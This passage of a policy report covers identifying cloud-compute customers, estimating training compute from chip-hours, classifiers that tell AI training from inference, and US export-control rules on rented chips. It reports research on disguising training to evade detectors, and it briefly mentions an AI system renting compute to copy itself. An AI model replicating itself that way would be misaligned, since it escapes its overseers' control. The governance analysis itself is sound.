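# What Governments Could Do with the Identity of Cloud Compute Customers

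## Cloud compute, customer identification and the rules so far

Cloud compute is computing power that a customer rents over the internet instead of buying the machines. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly refers to specialised chips (AI accelerators), which developers use to train models and then to run them for users. A training run is the computation that produces a model or a new version of one. A compute provider is a company that gives others access to AI chips in its data centers. To bill customers, providers record who rented how many chips and for how long. Governments and researchers want to use these records for other purposes, such as enforcing export controls or tracing attacks. Most of their proposals begin with customer identification (called know-your-customer, or KYC, in banking), which means establishing and recording which real person or company is behind an account.

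### Who rents out AI chips, and in what form

Training one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of accelerators in one place, with the power, cooling and fast network links to run them. Few developers can pay for such a site up front. Many therefore rent from companies large enough to run the hardware cheaply (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024).

The biggest of these companies are the hyperscalers, general cloud businesses with very large data centers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that three American hyperscalers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud) held about two-thirds of the roughly $180 billion world market for rented infrastructure in 2024. That market includes ordinary servers and storage, so these figures are only a rough guide to rented AI chips. Smaller providers such as CoreWeave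 and Lambda Labs specialize in renting out AI chips. Resellers rent capacity from a provider and sell it on, so the provider may know the reseller well but know nothing about the actual user.

Some heavy users of AI chips don't rent them from a cloud provider. Meta, for example, runs data centers mainly for itself, and such a company can train a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time) without opening a cloud account. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover this internal use too, so that a firm cannot avoid them by declining to call itself a customer. Without this, cloud records would miss part of frontier training.

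Cloud customers can rent anything from a bare machine to a finished product. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it. The machine may be "bare metal", which is a whole physical computer for one customer, or virtual, which is a share of a computer that software divides among several customers. A managed platform adds ready-made tools for building and running programs, and the provider looks after more of the system. With a finished AI service, the customer sends a question to a model that someone else has trained and gets an answer back, without direct access to the machine.

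How much a provider can see of a customer's work depends on the product. A company that runs a chatbot processes every request itself. A company that rents out bare machines ordinarily cannot inspect the customer's code or data, and providers design their systems to prevent this. The company still sees the hardware ordered, the hours used, and usually the power draw and network traffic. Heim and colleagues limit their proposals to IaaS and managed platforms where customers choose what to run, excluding finished services.

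### The banking model

Banks have been legally required to identify their customers for decades, and the proposals for cloud compute borrow heavily from those requirements. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, a US bank must obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before opening an account. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify and verify its beneficial owners, the people who own, control and profit from it. *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), lists two further duties. The bank must understand what the customer wants the account for, so that it can draw up a risk profile. It must also keep monitoring the account, update its information when the risk warrants it, and report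 suspicious transactions to FinCEN. Banks examine higher-risk customers more closely and may commission an intelligence report on the owners.

The laborious part of identifying a customer is finding its owner. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses a FinCEN definition of a beneficial owner as any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. Five partners who each own a fifth of a company would all fall below the ownership threshold, and only the vaguer test of control could identify any of them as a beneficial owner.

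The banking record is mixed, and Egan and Heim describe its problems. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers split their money across days and accounts, a practice called structuring. Complying with financial-crime rules cost institutions in the United States an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

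A FinCEN order of February 2026 freed banks from collecting the same ownership details every time an existing company customer opens another account, and on 17 November FinCEN proposed to make that relief permanent. The law firm WilmerHale welcomes the change in a note to clients, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), arguing that repeated collection adds friction and little value. The same would probably be true for cloud customers that open accounts often.

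### What cloud providers ask for today

Cloud providers ask customers for less information, and for their own reasons. When the US Commerce Department consulted the industry in 2021, it learned that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally require an email address and a payment method. The department summarized the answers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls.

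Heim and colleagues found that the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers list legal names, telephone numbers, card and bank details, tax identifiers, government-issued identity documents, and users' internet addresses, time zones and device languages. Providers use this information for billing, fraud detection and marketing. Customers can fake much of it, but they can hardly fake the usage figures on the bill, because the number of machines and the hours of use come from the provider's own systems. A billing record is therefore good evidence of how much computing an account used, but weaker evidence of who used it.

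The weakness may be easy to fix for the largest customers. Egan and Heim expect a company that rents compute at frontier scale to have its ownership documents ready, because its bank asks for the same ones.

### The American rules, 2021 to 2026

The US effort to identify cloud customers began as a response to hacking. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. Weeks earlier, in December 2020, investigators had uncovered the SolarWinds breach, in which operators linked to Russia entered US government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft's managed cloud services. Attackers rent American servers briefly, then move to others. If they rent through a foreign reseller that doesn't record customers' names, a court order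 may not reveal who they are. The order also provided for "special measures" that would let Commerce forbid or restrict accounts for customers from a country with many offenders, or for individual foreign persons with a pattern of abuse. The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. According to Allison and Triolo, the work then stalled amid resistance from industry.

Egan and Heim applied the idea to AI in 2023. Their scheme would apply above a compute threshold, the amount of computing at which a duty begins. They based the threshold on cumulative use, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), which a provider can calculate from the chip-hours it bills. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models. The government would have revised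 the threshold regularly, because better algorithms need less computing for the same result.

Above the threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, check them against government registries, and ask broadly what the compute was for. It would watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, and keep records of whom it had served or turned away. It would also tell the government about any customer who matched an official high-risk profile. Warning signs could include being on a US sanctions or export list, having unclear funding, or requesting far more compute than the leading models need. The Commerce Department would need staff to run the system, and the United States would have to persuade other countries to adopt matching rules.

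Egan and Heim preferred monitoring and targeted limits to a blanket ban on Chinese access to American cloud chips, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any moment but nobody can recall an exported one. This argument recurs throughout the later debate. They acknowledged that some small models already raised concerns about biochemical weapons and would fall far below any sensible threshold, and that a customer's stated purpose is hard to check. A developer could also split a project among accounts or providers to stay under the threshold, as people do with bank deposits to avoid reporting rules, and providers that share information to catch this may run into antitrust law.

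President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, adopted part of the idea. It called for US IaaS providers to report to the Commerce Department whenever a foreign person dealt with them to train a large model that could help in malicious cyber activity, and for foreign resellers to check their customers' identities. On 29 January 2024 the department published a proposed rule to carry out both orders.

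Under that rule, every US provider and US reseller would have run a written customer identification program and required its foreign resellers to do the same. The provider would have collected every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would have verified the identity of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using any methods that supported a reasonable belief about who they were. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identification numbers, which banks must collect, because it considered the requirement unduly burdensome. The program would have had to state when the provider would refuse an account, monitor it more closely or close it if verification failed. The separate reports on foreign training runs would have given the expected amount of computing,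 the start and end dates, and details of the model and the customer's cybersecurity.

The duty to identify customers was broader than Egan and Heim's plan because it had no compute threshold and covered free trials, so it applied even to a foreign student with a trial server. It was also narrower because it covered only foreign customers, so an American company training the largest model in the world did not have to prove who it was. Providers might not know which customers were foreign, and a customer who passed for American would go unverified. The Bureau asked commenters whether the data on its list would let providers tell foreign customers from the rest.

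Allison and Triolo expected final rules before the end of 2024, but none came. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the basis for the training-run reports. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984, the basis for the identification duty, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had urged the government to revise or rescind. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and in late 2026 there is no sign of a final version or a formal withdrawal. American cloud providers therefore have no general duty to verify who their customers are. Since 19 November 2026, however, much depends on where a large customer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters, because of an export-control rule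 described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What a provider could do, and for whom

Identifying a customer has an effect only if someone acts on the information. Heim and colleagues describe four roles that cloud providers could play: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

Securing means protecting models and data with guards, firewalls and up-to-date hardware. According to the paper, current practice will stop most opportunists but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. Securing depends less on customer identification than the other roles do.

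Record keeping means storing information on who used how much computing. Providers already do most of this, and the records can contribute to national statistics or help to reconstruct an incident. Verifying means actively checking who the customer is, whether a job is training a model or running one (workload classification), and how many operations it has used (compute accounting). Heim and colleagues think all of this is likely feasible for very large jobs. Providers currently cannot check which data went into a model without looking at the customer's code or data.

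Enforcing means limiting or cutting off access. Providers routinely close accounts, but they cannot yet block a particular model without seeing what the customer runs. Heim and colleagues distinguish enforcing from verifying, because a provider may refuse access based on intelligence from a government agency, and a violation that the provider discovers may lead to an investigation without a shutdown. They treat reporting as a separate question. A provider may keep its records and release them only under existing legal powers such as a warrant, or the law may require it to notify a regulator without being asked.

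Governments and researchers have six purposes in mind for these powers. Export-control officials want to know whether a customer is, or belongs to, a company barred from having advanced chips. Governments want early notice of very large training runs. Regulators want to check a developer's reports of its compute use against the provider's figures. Investigators want to trace a harmful model or a cyberattack to whoever rented the machines. Licensing authorities want providers to refuse compute to developers that lack a licence or neglect a safety duty. States that agree to limit training would want evidence that the others are keeping to the limit.

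These purposes differ in whom the provider must identify, when, and in what detail, as well as in who receives the information and what happens as a result. An investigator can use a name months after the event if it is real and the provider still has it. A licensing authority needs the name before the computation begins. An export-control official may have the customer's correct name and still reach the wrong conclusion if nobody has checked who owns the company.

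## What a provider's records can show about a training run

To connect a company with a training run, an official needs linked records of the company's legal identity and owner, its account, the chips allocated to the account, the hours of use, the number of operations those hours represent, and the type of job. Providers know the account, chips, hours and operations well because they bill for this usage, but they know less about the customer's identity and the type of job.

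### From the company to its chips

Customers can fake much of the information that providers already hold about them. Before relying on a customer's name, a provider would have to collect registration and ownership documents and check them against outside sources. Heim and colleagues think this is feasible at frontier scale, where customers are mostly large corporations and there are few enough to investigate each one thoroughly. A well-funded customer determined to hide its identity would be harder to verify. Websites already claim to produce AI-generated photographs of fake identity cards, and the same methods might produce fake business documents. Egan and Heim also consider an AI system that tries to rent compute to copy itself. Requiring a real legal entity behind every account would be one safeguard.

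A company may also have several accounts, opened by subsidiaries, departments or contractors. Unless the provider adds up use across these accounts, one very large customer can look like five medium-sized ones. A shared bank account or internet address may suggest a connection, but ownership records are better evidence, and providers don't routinely collect them.

Once the provider has identified the right account, it can rely on its own usage records, which measure use by the second or hour for machines rented on demand and by the day or month for reserved ones. The provider also knows how it has wired the machines together. The chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly, so machines that cannot communicate cannot share a job. The bill shows how much computing was available to the customer, which may be more than the customer used because reserved chips can sit idle.

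### From chip-hours to operations

Compute accounting turns those hours into a number of operations:

**total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds**

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chip actually reaches, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the European Commission, calls estimating training compute from these hardware figures the hardware-based approach, and the European Commission (2025) includes it in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training data, but a cloud provider normally knows neither.

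Suppose a customer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, the level at which Executive Order 14110 required reports, on 50,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The NVIDIA datasheet gives the faster version of the H100 a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Ordinary training doesn't use it, so the relevant speed is half as high, about 989 trillion. At 40 percent utilization the 50,000 chips together perform 1.98 × 10^19 operations per second, and they need about 5.06 million seconds for the run. This is about 58 days, or 70 million chip-hours. Utilization makes a large difference:

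| Utilization | Days on 50,000 chips | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 78 | 94 million |
| 40% | 58 | 70 million |
| 50% | 47 | 56 million |

A provider has to work backwards from the bill to estimate how much computation a customer used. Seventy million chip-hours could mean 0.75 × 10^26 FLOP at 30 percent utilization or 1.25 × 10^26 at 50 percent, so the same bill can fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold. But the provider can rule out some cases. Even at full speed, 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers take about 28 million H100-hours, so a customer that rented fewer cannot have reached the threshold on those chips with that number format.

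The number format matters because an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the customer trains in 8-bit and the provider assumes 16-bit, the provider will count half the operations at the same utilization. Total processing performance, the US export-control measure of chip speed, corrects for this by multiplying speed by bit length. The version of the chip also matters. The H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot reaches only about 756 trillion operations per second without sparsity, so the same run would take 50,000 of those chips about 77 days.

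Published examples can get these details wrong. Heim and colleagues write that 10^26 operations require around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. At 989 trillion operations per second each, those chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26. A rule that relies on this formula should therefore specify the speed and number format for each chip.

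Providers can also measure utilization instead of assuming it. Counters inside the chips record how many instructions the chips execute, and software can track data moving to and from memory. Some providers already collect such figures to keep their machines working. Even with these measurements, it may be unclear whether a customer used its hours for one large run, several small ones, failed experiments, or answering users' questions, so the account's total is only an upper limit on the computation used for any single job.

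Electricity might seem a good independent check, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a data center's operator could hide from a trusted power meter. The energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, the location of the data and the chip's voltage, none of which a meter can detect. A small amount of energy-hungry work can produce the same reading as a large amount of efficient work. In simplified form, the energy reading limits hidden work as follows:

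**hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest possible energy per hidden operation**

The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. With measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips, the worst-case bound on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. It can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41 of capacity. The worst-case bound fell to 0.059 only when the inspector had further powers, such as rerunning the declared work under the same operating conditions. In this study the suspect is the building's operator, whereas a cloud provider is checking its customers. Chip-hours already give the provider a firm upper limit on a customer's computing,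 and a power reading alone probably adds little.

### Telling training from running a model

A customer that uses seventy million chip-hours may be training a model or running a popular chatbot for a few months. Providers can try to tell which by classifying the workload. The simplest clue is the hardware order, because a customer that wants tens of thousands of chips on one fast network is more likely than others to be planning a large training run. Heim and colleagues expect such a run to keep its chips steadily busy and to exchange little data with the internet. Its machines also communicate with each other in recognizable patterns. The six commercial providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed said they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

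A model answering a question (inference) makes only a forward pass, in which data run through the model once. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and an optimizer update, which makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much as inference for the same amount of text. Memory speed probably limits the optimizer update, and the chip's power draw dips briefly during the update. When many chips train together, they repeat a cycle of computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the whole site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle.

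Earlier classifiers distinguished between types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy on a public set of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues were cautious about such results because the researchers who tested the classifiers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. They also cautioned that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator.

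In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect AI training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, taken once a second. The readings cover how busy the chip and its memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. The data came from about 1,400 runs on nine models of chip, and included scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining as well as AI. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and with accuracy above 99 percent on types of chip that were missing from its training data.

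The false-positive rate was 3.06 percent, so about 31 of every 1,000 half-minute samples of inference or other non-training work would look like training. A provider with thousands of customers couldn't report every such alarm, but it could wait to see whether the signal lasts, or raise the confidence level required to label a job as training. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to prefer a higher threshold, to avoid flagging legitimate customers, and expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms.

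The researchers also tested the classifier on disguised jobs. Its accuracy averaged 92.2 percent on types of disguise it had not seen before, but fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier version. When the evader spread a job over several chips, the classifier caught it at least 99.6 percent of the time, because communication between the chips gave further clues. But the largest machines in the study had eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands of such machines.

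These results also hold only if the customer cannot forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system or the hardware, which is realistic for a virtual machine. A customer that rents a whole physical computer often installs its own operating system, and the provider would then need a separate way to read the chip. If the data center's operator is the suspect, the readings can be trusted only if the hardware is tamper-resistant and the data is signed.

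Measuring from outside the chip avoids forged readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had seen only the other three disguises. It caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the four. The hardest to detect was a light form of fine-tuning mixed with inference, for which it caught 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98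 percent. Using the probe requires access to each machine, and the experiment covered only one chip.

A meter for a whole building would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to find the once-a-second rhythm of training in a site's total power draw. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or one slow machine holds up the rest, and simple tests for a fixed frequency then lose it. The paper's method, adapted from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, follows the frequency as it changes. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, from five-minute recordings by a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

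A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a method that accumulates evidence over a day and wrongly flags about one honest site in a thousand. It detected 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise they found. With that disguise, a small test model needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. The researchers don't know whether the increase would be as large at frontier scale.

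The power data came from a simulation, because real measurements at this scale are proprietary. The rhythm in the power draw also doesn't prove that a site is training a model, since a program unrelated to AI, or a model answering a large batch of questions offline, can repeat at the same pace. An operator could also smooth the power draw with batteries, which some sites may install anyway to protect the grid.

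Together, the three studies make it likely that a provider could recognize ordinary large-scale training by a customer that isn't hiding it. None of them tested a determined evader on a real frontier cluster, so they are much weaker evidence about that case. Heim and colleagues propose using classification to check what customers say. A provider would first identify which of its hardware configurations can train a frontier model and collect examples of different jobs on each. It would then ask customers using those configurations to declare their purpose, compare the declaration with the classifier's result, and investigate when the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

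### What stays hidden without the code and data

A provider would learn little about the model itself even from a perfect classifier. Power readings and bills don't show which data a developer used, whether it ran safety tests, or what the results were. Executive Order 14110 set special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, but a provider can't tell from its ordinary records whether a customer is training on DNA or text. Providers promise not to open customers' files unless they have permission, need to keep the machines running, or must obey a legal order, and Heim and colleagues consider routine access unacceptable.

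Confidential computing might let a customer prove selected facts while keeping everything else secret. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs programs in isolation and can sign a statement about the program it has run. The H100 and recent data-center processors from AMD and Intel have one. A developer could run an agreed safety test inside the protected area and send the signed result to its provider or directly to a regulator, which would check the signature without seeing the model. In principle, the developer could also prove that it did or did not train on a certain dataset.

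These techniques are further along for testing finished models than for checking how a developer trained them. Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated them in commercial operation, and one proposed way of verifying training data required the developer to share sensitive data with the inspector. A signed statement also covers only the computation it describes, not work on other chips. A good test result is of little use to a regulator unless the statement also shows that the tested model is the one the developer released. Proving that something did not happen is especially hard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes FlexHEG as an early-stage proposal for secure hardware that would provide such proof by accounting for all the computing a chip performs.

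### Where the records stop

All of these methods require a provider that can see the whole job, but often there is no provider or it can't see all of the job.

A cloud bill is useful for checking a developer's own report because another company wrote it. A developer that owns its chips leaves no customer record. Heim and colleagues propose rules that cover internal use, which would produce records of how much computing the developer used, but those records would come from the developer itself.

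When a user rents compute through a reseller, the provider can link its technical data to an account, but only the reseller may know the user's name. Requiring the reseller to verify its customers helps only if someone can also match their names to the provider's machines.

A provider can fairly easily add up a customer's work across its own data centers, but it cannot see any part of a run that the customer has placed with a competitor. Heim and colleagues partly address this problem. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, the developer of the next generation would have to split its run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Few companies can supply that much computing. The argument is weaker for a run that exceeds the threshold by less. For example, a run of 2 ×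 10^26 FLOP, split evenly among three providers, would leave each with a record of about 0.67 × 10^26 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^26.

Training normally needs very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before exchanging results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that these methods make it significantly more feasible to divide a run among providers, but that it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try. A provider might notice large, regular transfers to outside addresses but would struggle to interpret them without information from other providers. A customer that moves an unfinished model from one provider to the next may rent enough chips at once to stand out, even if its total use at each provider does not. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the cumulative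 amount.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because much of it looks like running a model. The model produces many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the model. The software that generates the attempts is the same kind that serves ordinary users. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that producing the attempts took 49 percent of each training step's time in their own basic test and 58 percent when the model wrote longer answers. Other studies they reviewed put the share at 70 percent, 85 percent or more than 90 percent.

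The tests of workload classification provide little evidence about training runs with a generating phase. Every training sample that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded contained at least one complete optimizer update, but a five-second sample from the middle of the generating phase would contain none. Rahman and Tajdari's undisguised training runs were limited to supervised training, distributed training and light fine-tuning. If the generating phase takes 70 percent of the time and a provider labels it as inference, the provider will record only 30 percent of the run's chip-hours as training.

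A provider's records may still show signs of training. Gholipour and colleagues describe how the system sends the updated model to the generating machines after each step, and how machines that finish early may sit idle until the slowest attempt is done. Neither pattern is typical of a service for users. However, a classifier would need data from the whole cluster over a long enough period to detect the cycle, and developers are trying to remove the idle time because it wastes money.

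*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may become too unreliable to base regulation on, as models gain more of their ability from the computing they use while answering. A limit on a customer's total computing would not depend on that distinction, but it would also apply to companies that only run a popular model for many users.

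## Enforcing chip export controls on rented compute

On 19 November 2026, the United States set a limit on the chip capacity that companies from China and other embargoed countries may rent in foreign data centers. The limit covers both training and running models, so an export-control official does not need to know which one a customer is doing. To enforce the limit, someone has to know who rents the chips, who owns that company and how many chips it can use.

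### Why a company could rent chips that it could not buy

BIS has expanded its controls on advanced AI chips several times since October 2022, largely to make it harder for Chinese companies to develop frontier models. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the policy on the most advanced chips as a ban.

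The controls also cover what Chinese companies buy abroad. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell the chips to any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. China, Russia, Iran and Cuba are in this group, and BIS treats Macau the same way. The law firm Hogan Lovells gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider in a third country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the requirement on 31 May, possibly because some exporters doubted that it still applied.

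In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. To BIS, an export meant shipping hardware or software out of the country, or letting someone abroad download the software. A developer in Beijing who logs in to a server in Malaysia receives the results of a computation without receiving the chip. A Singaporean company could therefore buy chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them all to a Chinese developer that would have needed a licence to buy them.

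### How much computing Chinese companies rent

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites an estimate that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s abroad, which gives China about 60 percent more computing power than it would otherwise have. If both figures refer to the same stock of chips, China would have the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s without renting, and rented chips would make up more than a third of the total.

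Such an estimate needs two numbers: how many chips a data center holds, and what share of them Chinese tenants use. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips from sales records or the site's power supply. The Chinese share depends on private contracts, and sometimes on who owns an unfamiliar tenant. The US government apparently had no full count of its own in the summer of 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented such chips, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

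Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China itself. This figure is easy to mistake for an estimate of renting, but it counts chips located in China. Their public evidence is trade data. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the difference arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia therefore appears as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures.

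The customs category includes ordinary servers, which Chinese companies may buy freely, so the gap alone proves little about AI chips. Nanos and colleagues rely instead on price. The Indonesian and Malaysian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which they consider far too much for ordinary servers. They estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, excluding chips that Malaysian companies own and rent to customers elsewhere.

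The price is good evidence that many of these machines were AI servers. It is weaker evidence that all of them were shipped illegally, since a customs total does not show which chips they contained or whether the seller had a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how the agency reviews licence applications for some chips, so some shipments may have been legal.

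An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s, more than the IAPS figure for rented chips. Both estimates are rough, but smuggling may well be as large a problem as renting. Identifying cloud customers does little about smuggling, because no foreign provider has a customer file on whoever uses a smuggled chip in a Chinese data center.

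### Megaspeed

Investigators of Megaspeed International have had to consider renting, smuggling and ownership together. According to the Associated Press, the Singapore-based company supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the company began as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business.

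Renting to Chinese customers was lawful at the time, but moving restricted servers on to China without a licence was illegal. If Megaspeed had a Chinese ultimate parent, suppliers would also have needed a licence to sell it the chips, even if every server stayed in Malaysia. American investigators have looked into both the suspected smuggling and Megaspeed's ownership.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month Commerce agents inspected a site with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. These dates come from a joint statement by the two departments, which Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*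 (2026) summarizes.

On 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia's decision, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of organizations that may receive American goods only under licence. BIS will normally deny licences to these seven. It acted amid a scandal over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former head of Megaspeed. In its filing, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bot Mutiny had found no report of criminal charges by 24 November.

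One of the other six companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore. CNBC, citing Reuters, identified it as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, although BIS named no parent in the listing. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. Anyone who checked only the company's name against the list before 23 November would have found no match, and nothing in the name suggests a link to Alibaba.

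Better customer records at Megaspeed could have identified its tenants, though the company under suspicion would have written those records itself. It took an inspection, not customer records, to show whether the servers were still in Malaysia. Singapore is investigating the related question of whether exporters falsely declared Malaysia as the destination of servers that then went elsewhere.

### What the November rule requires

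*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) sets out the new limit. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them between or within foreign countries, if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that gives a customer from an embargoed country access to a significant amount of computing. A customer counts as coming from such a country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there or in Macau. The rule also covers access through intermediaries. BIS will decide each application on its merits and could, for example, allow a customer but require monitoring.

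"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), added up over the chips. For the faster H100, speed (in trillions of operations per second) times bit length gives:

**989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip**

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips**

The same calculation for other Nvidia chips, using their published 16-bit speeds without sparsity, gives:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
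| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 (ordinary server slot) | 12,096 | about 990 |
| H100 (faster version) | 15,824 | about 760 |
| GB200 (per graphics processor) | 40,000 | 300 |

Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 processors, so a customer would pass the threshold with its fifth rack.

This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of frontier training. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore also applies to mid-sized developers and to companies that run a model for many users. A provider can check the threshold when it signs a contract, without estimating utilization or classifying the customer's jobs, because TPP depends only on which chips the provider makes available and how many.

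Counting the chips may be harder. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider that runs 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Singapore for a Chinese customer would exceed the limit only if the two sites count as linked.

It is also unclear how the rule treats several unrelated Chinese customers at one site. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", while the law firm Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If five Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s, each has about 3.2 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million, so whether the data center needs a licence depends on whether BIS adds their chips together. The firm expects how to add up chips to be one of the main topics of industry comments.

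### Knowledge, changes of use and existing customers

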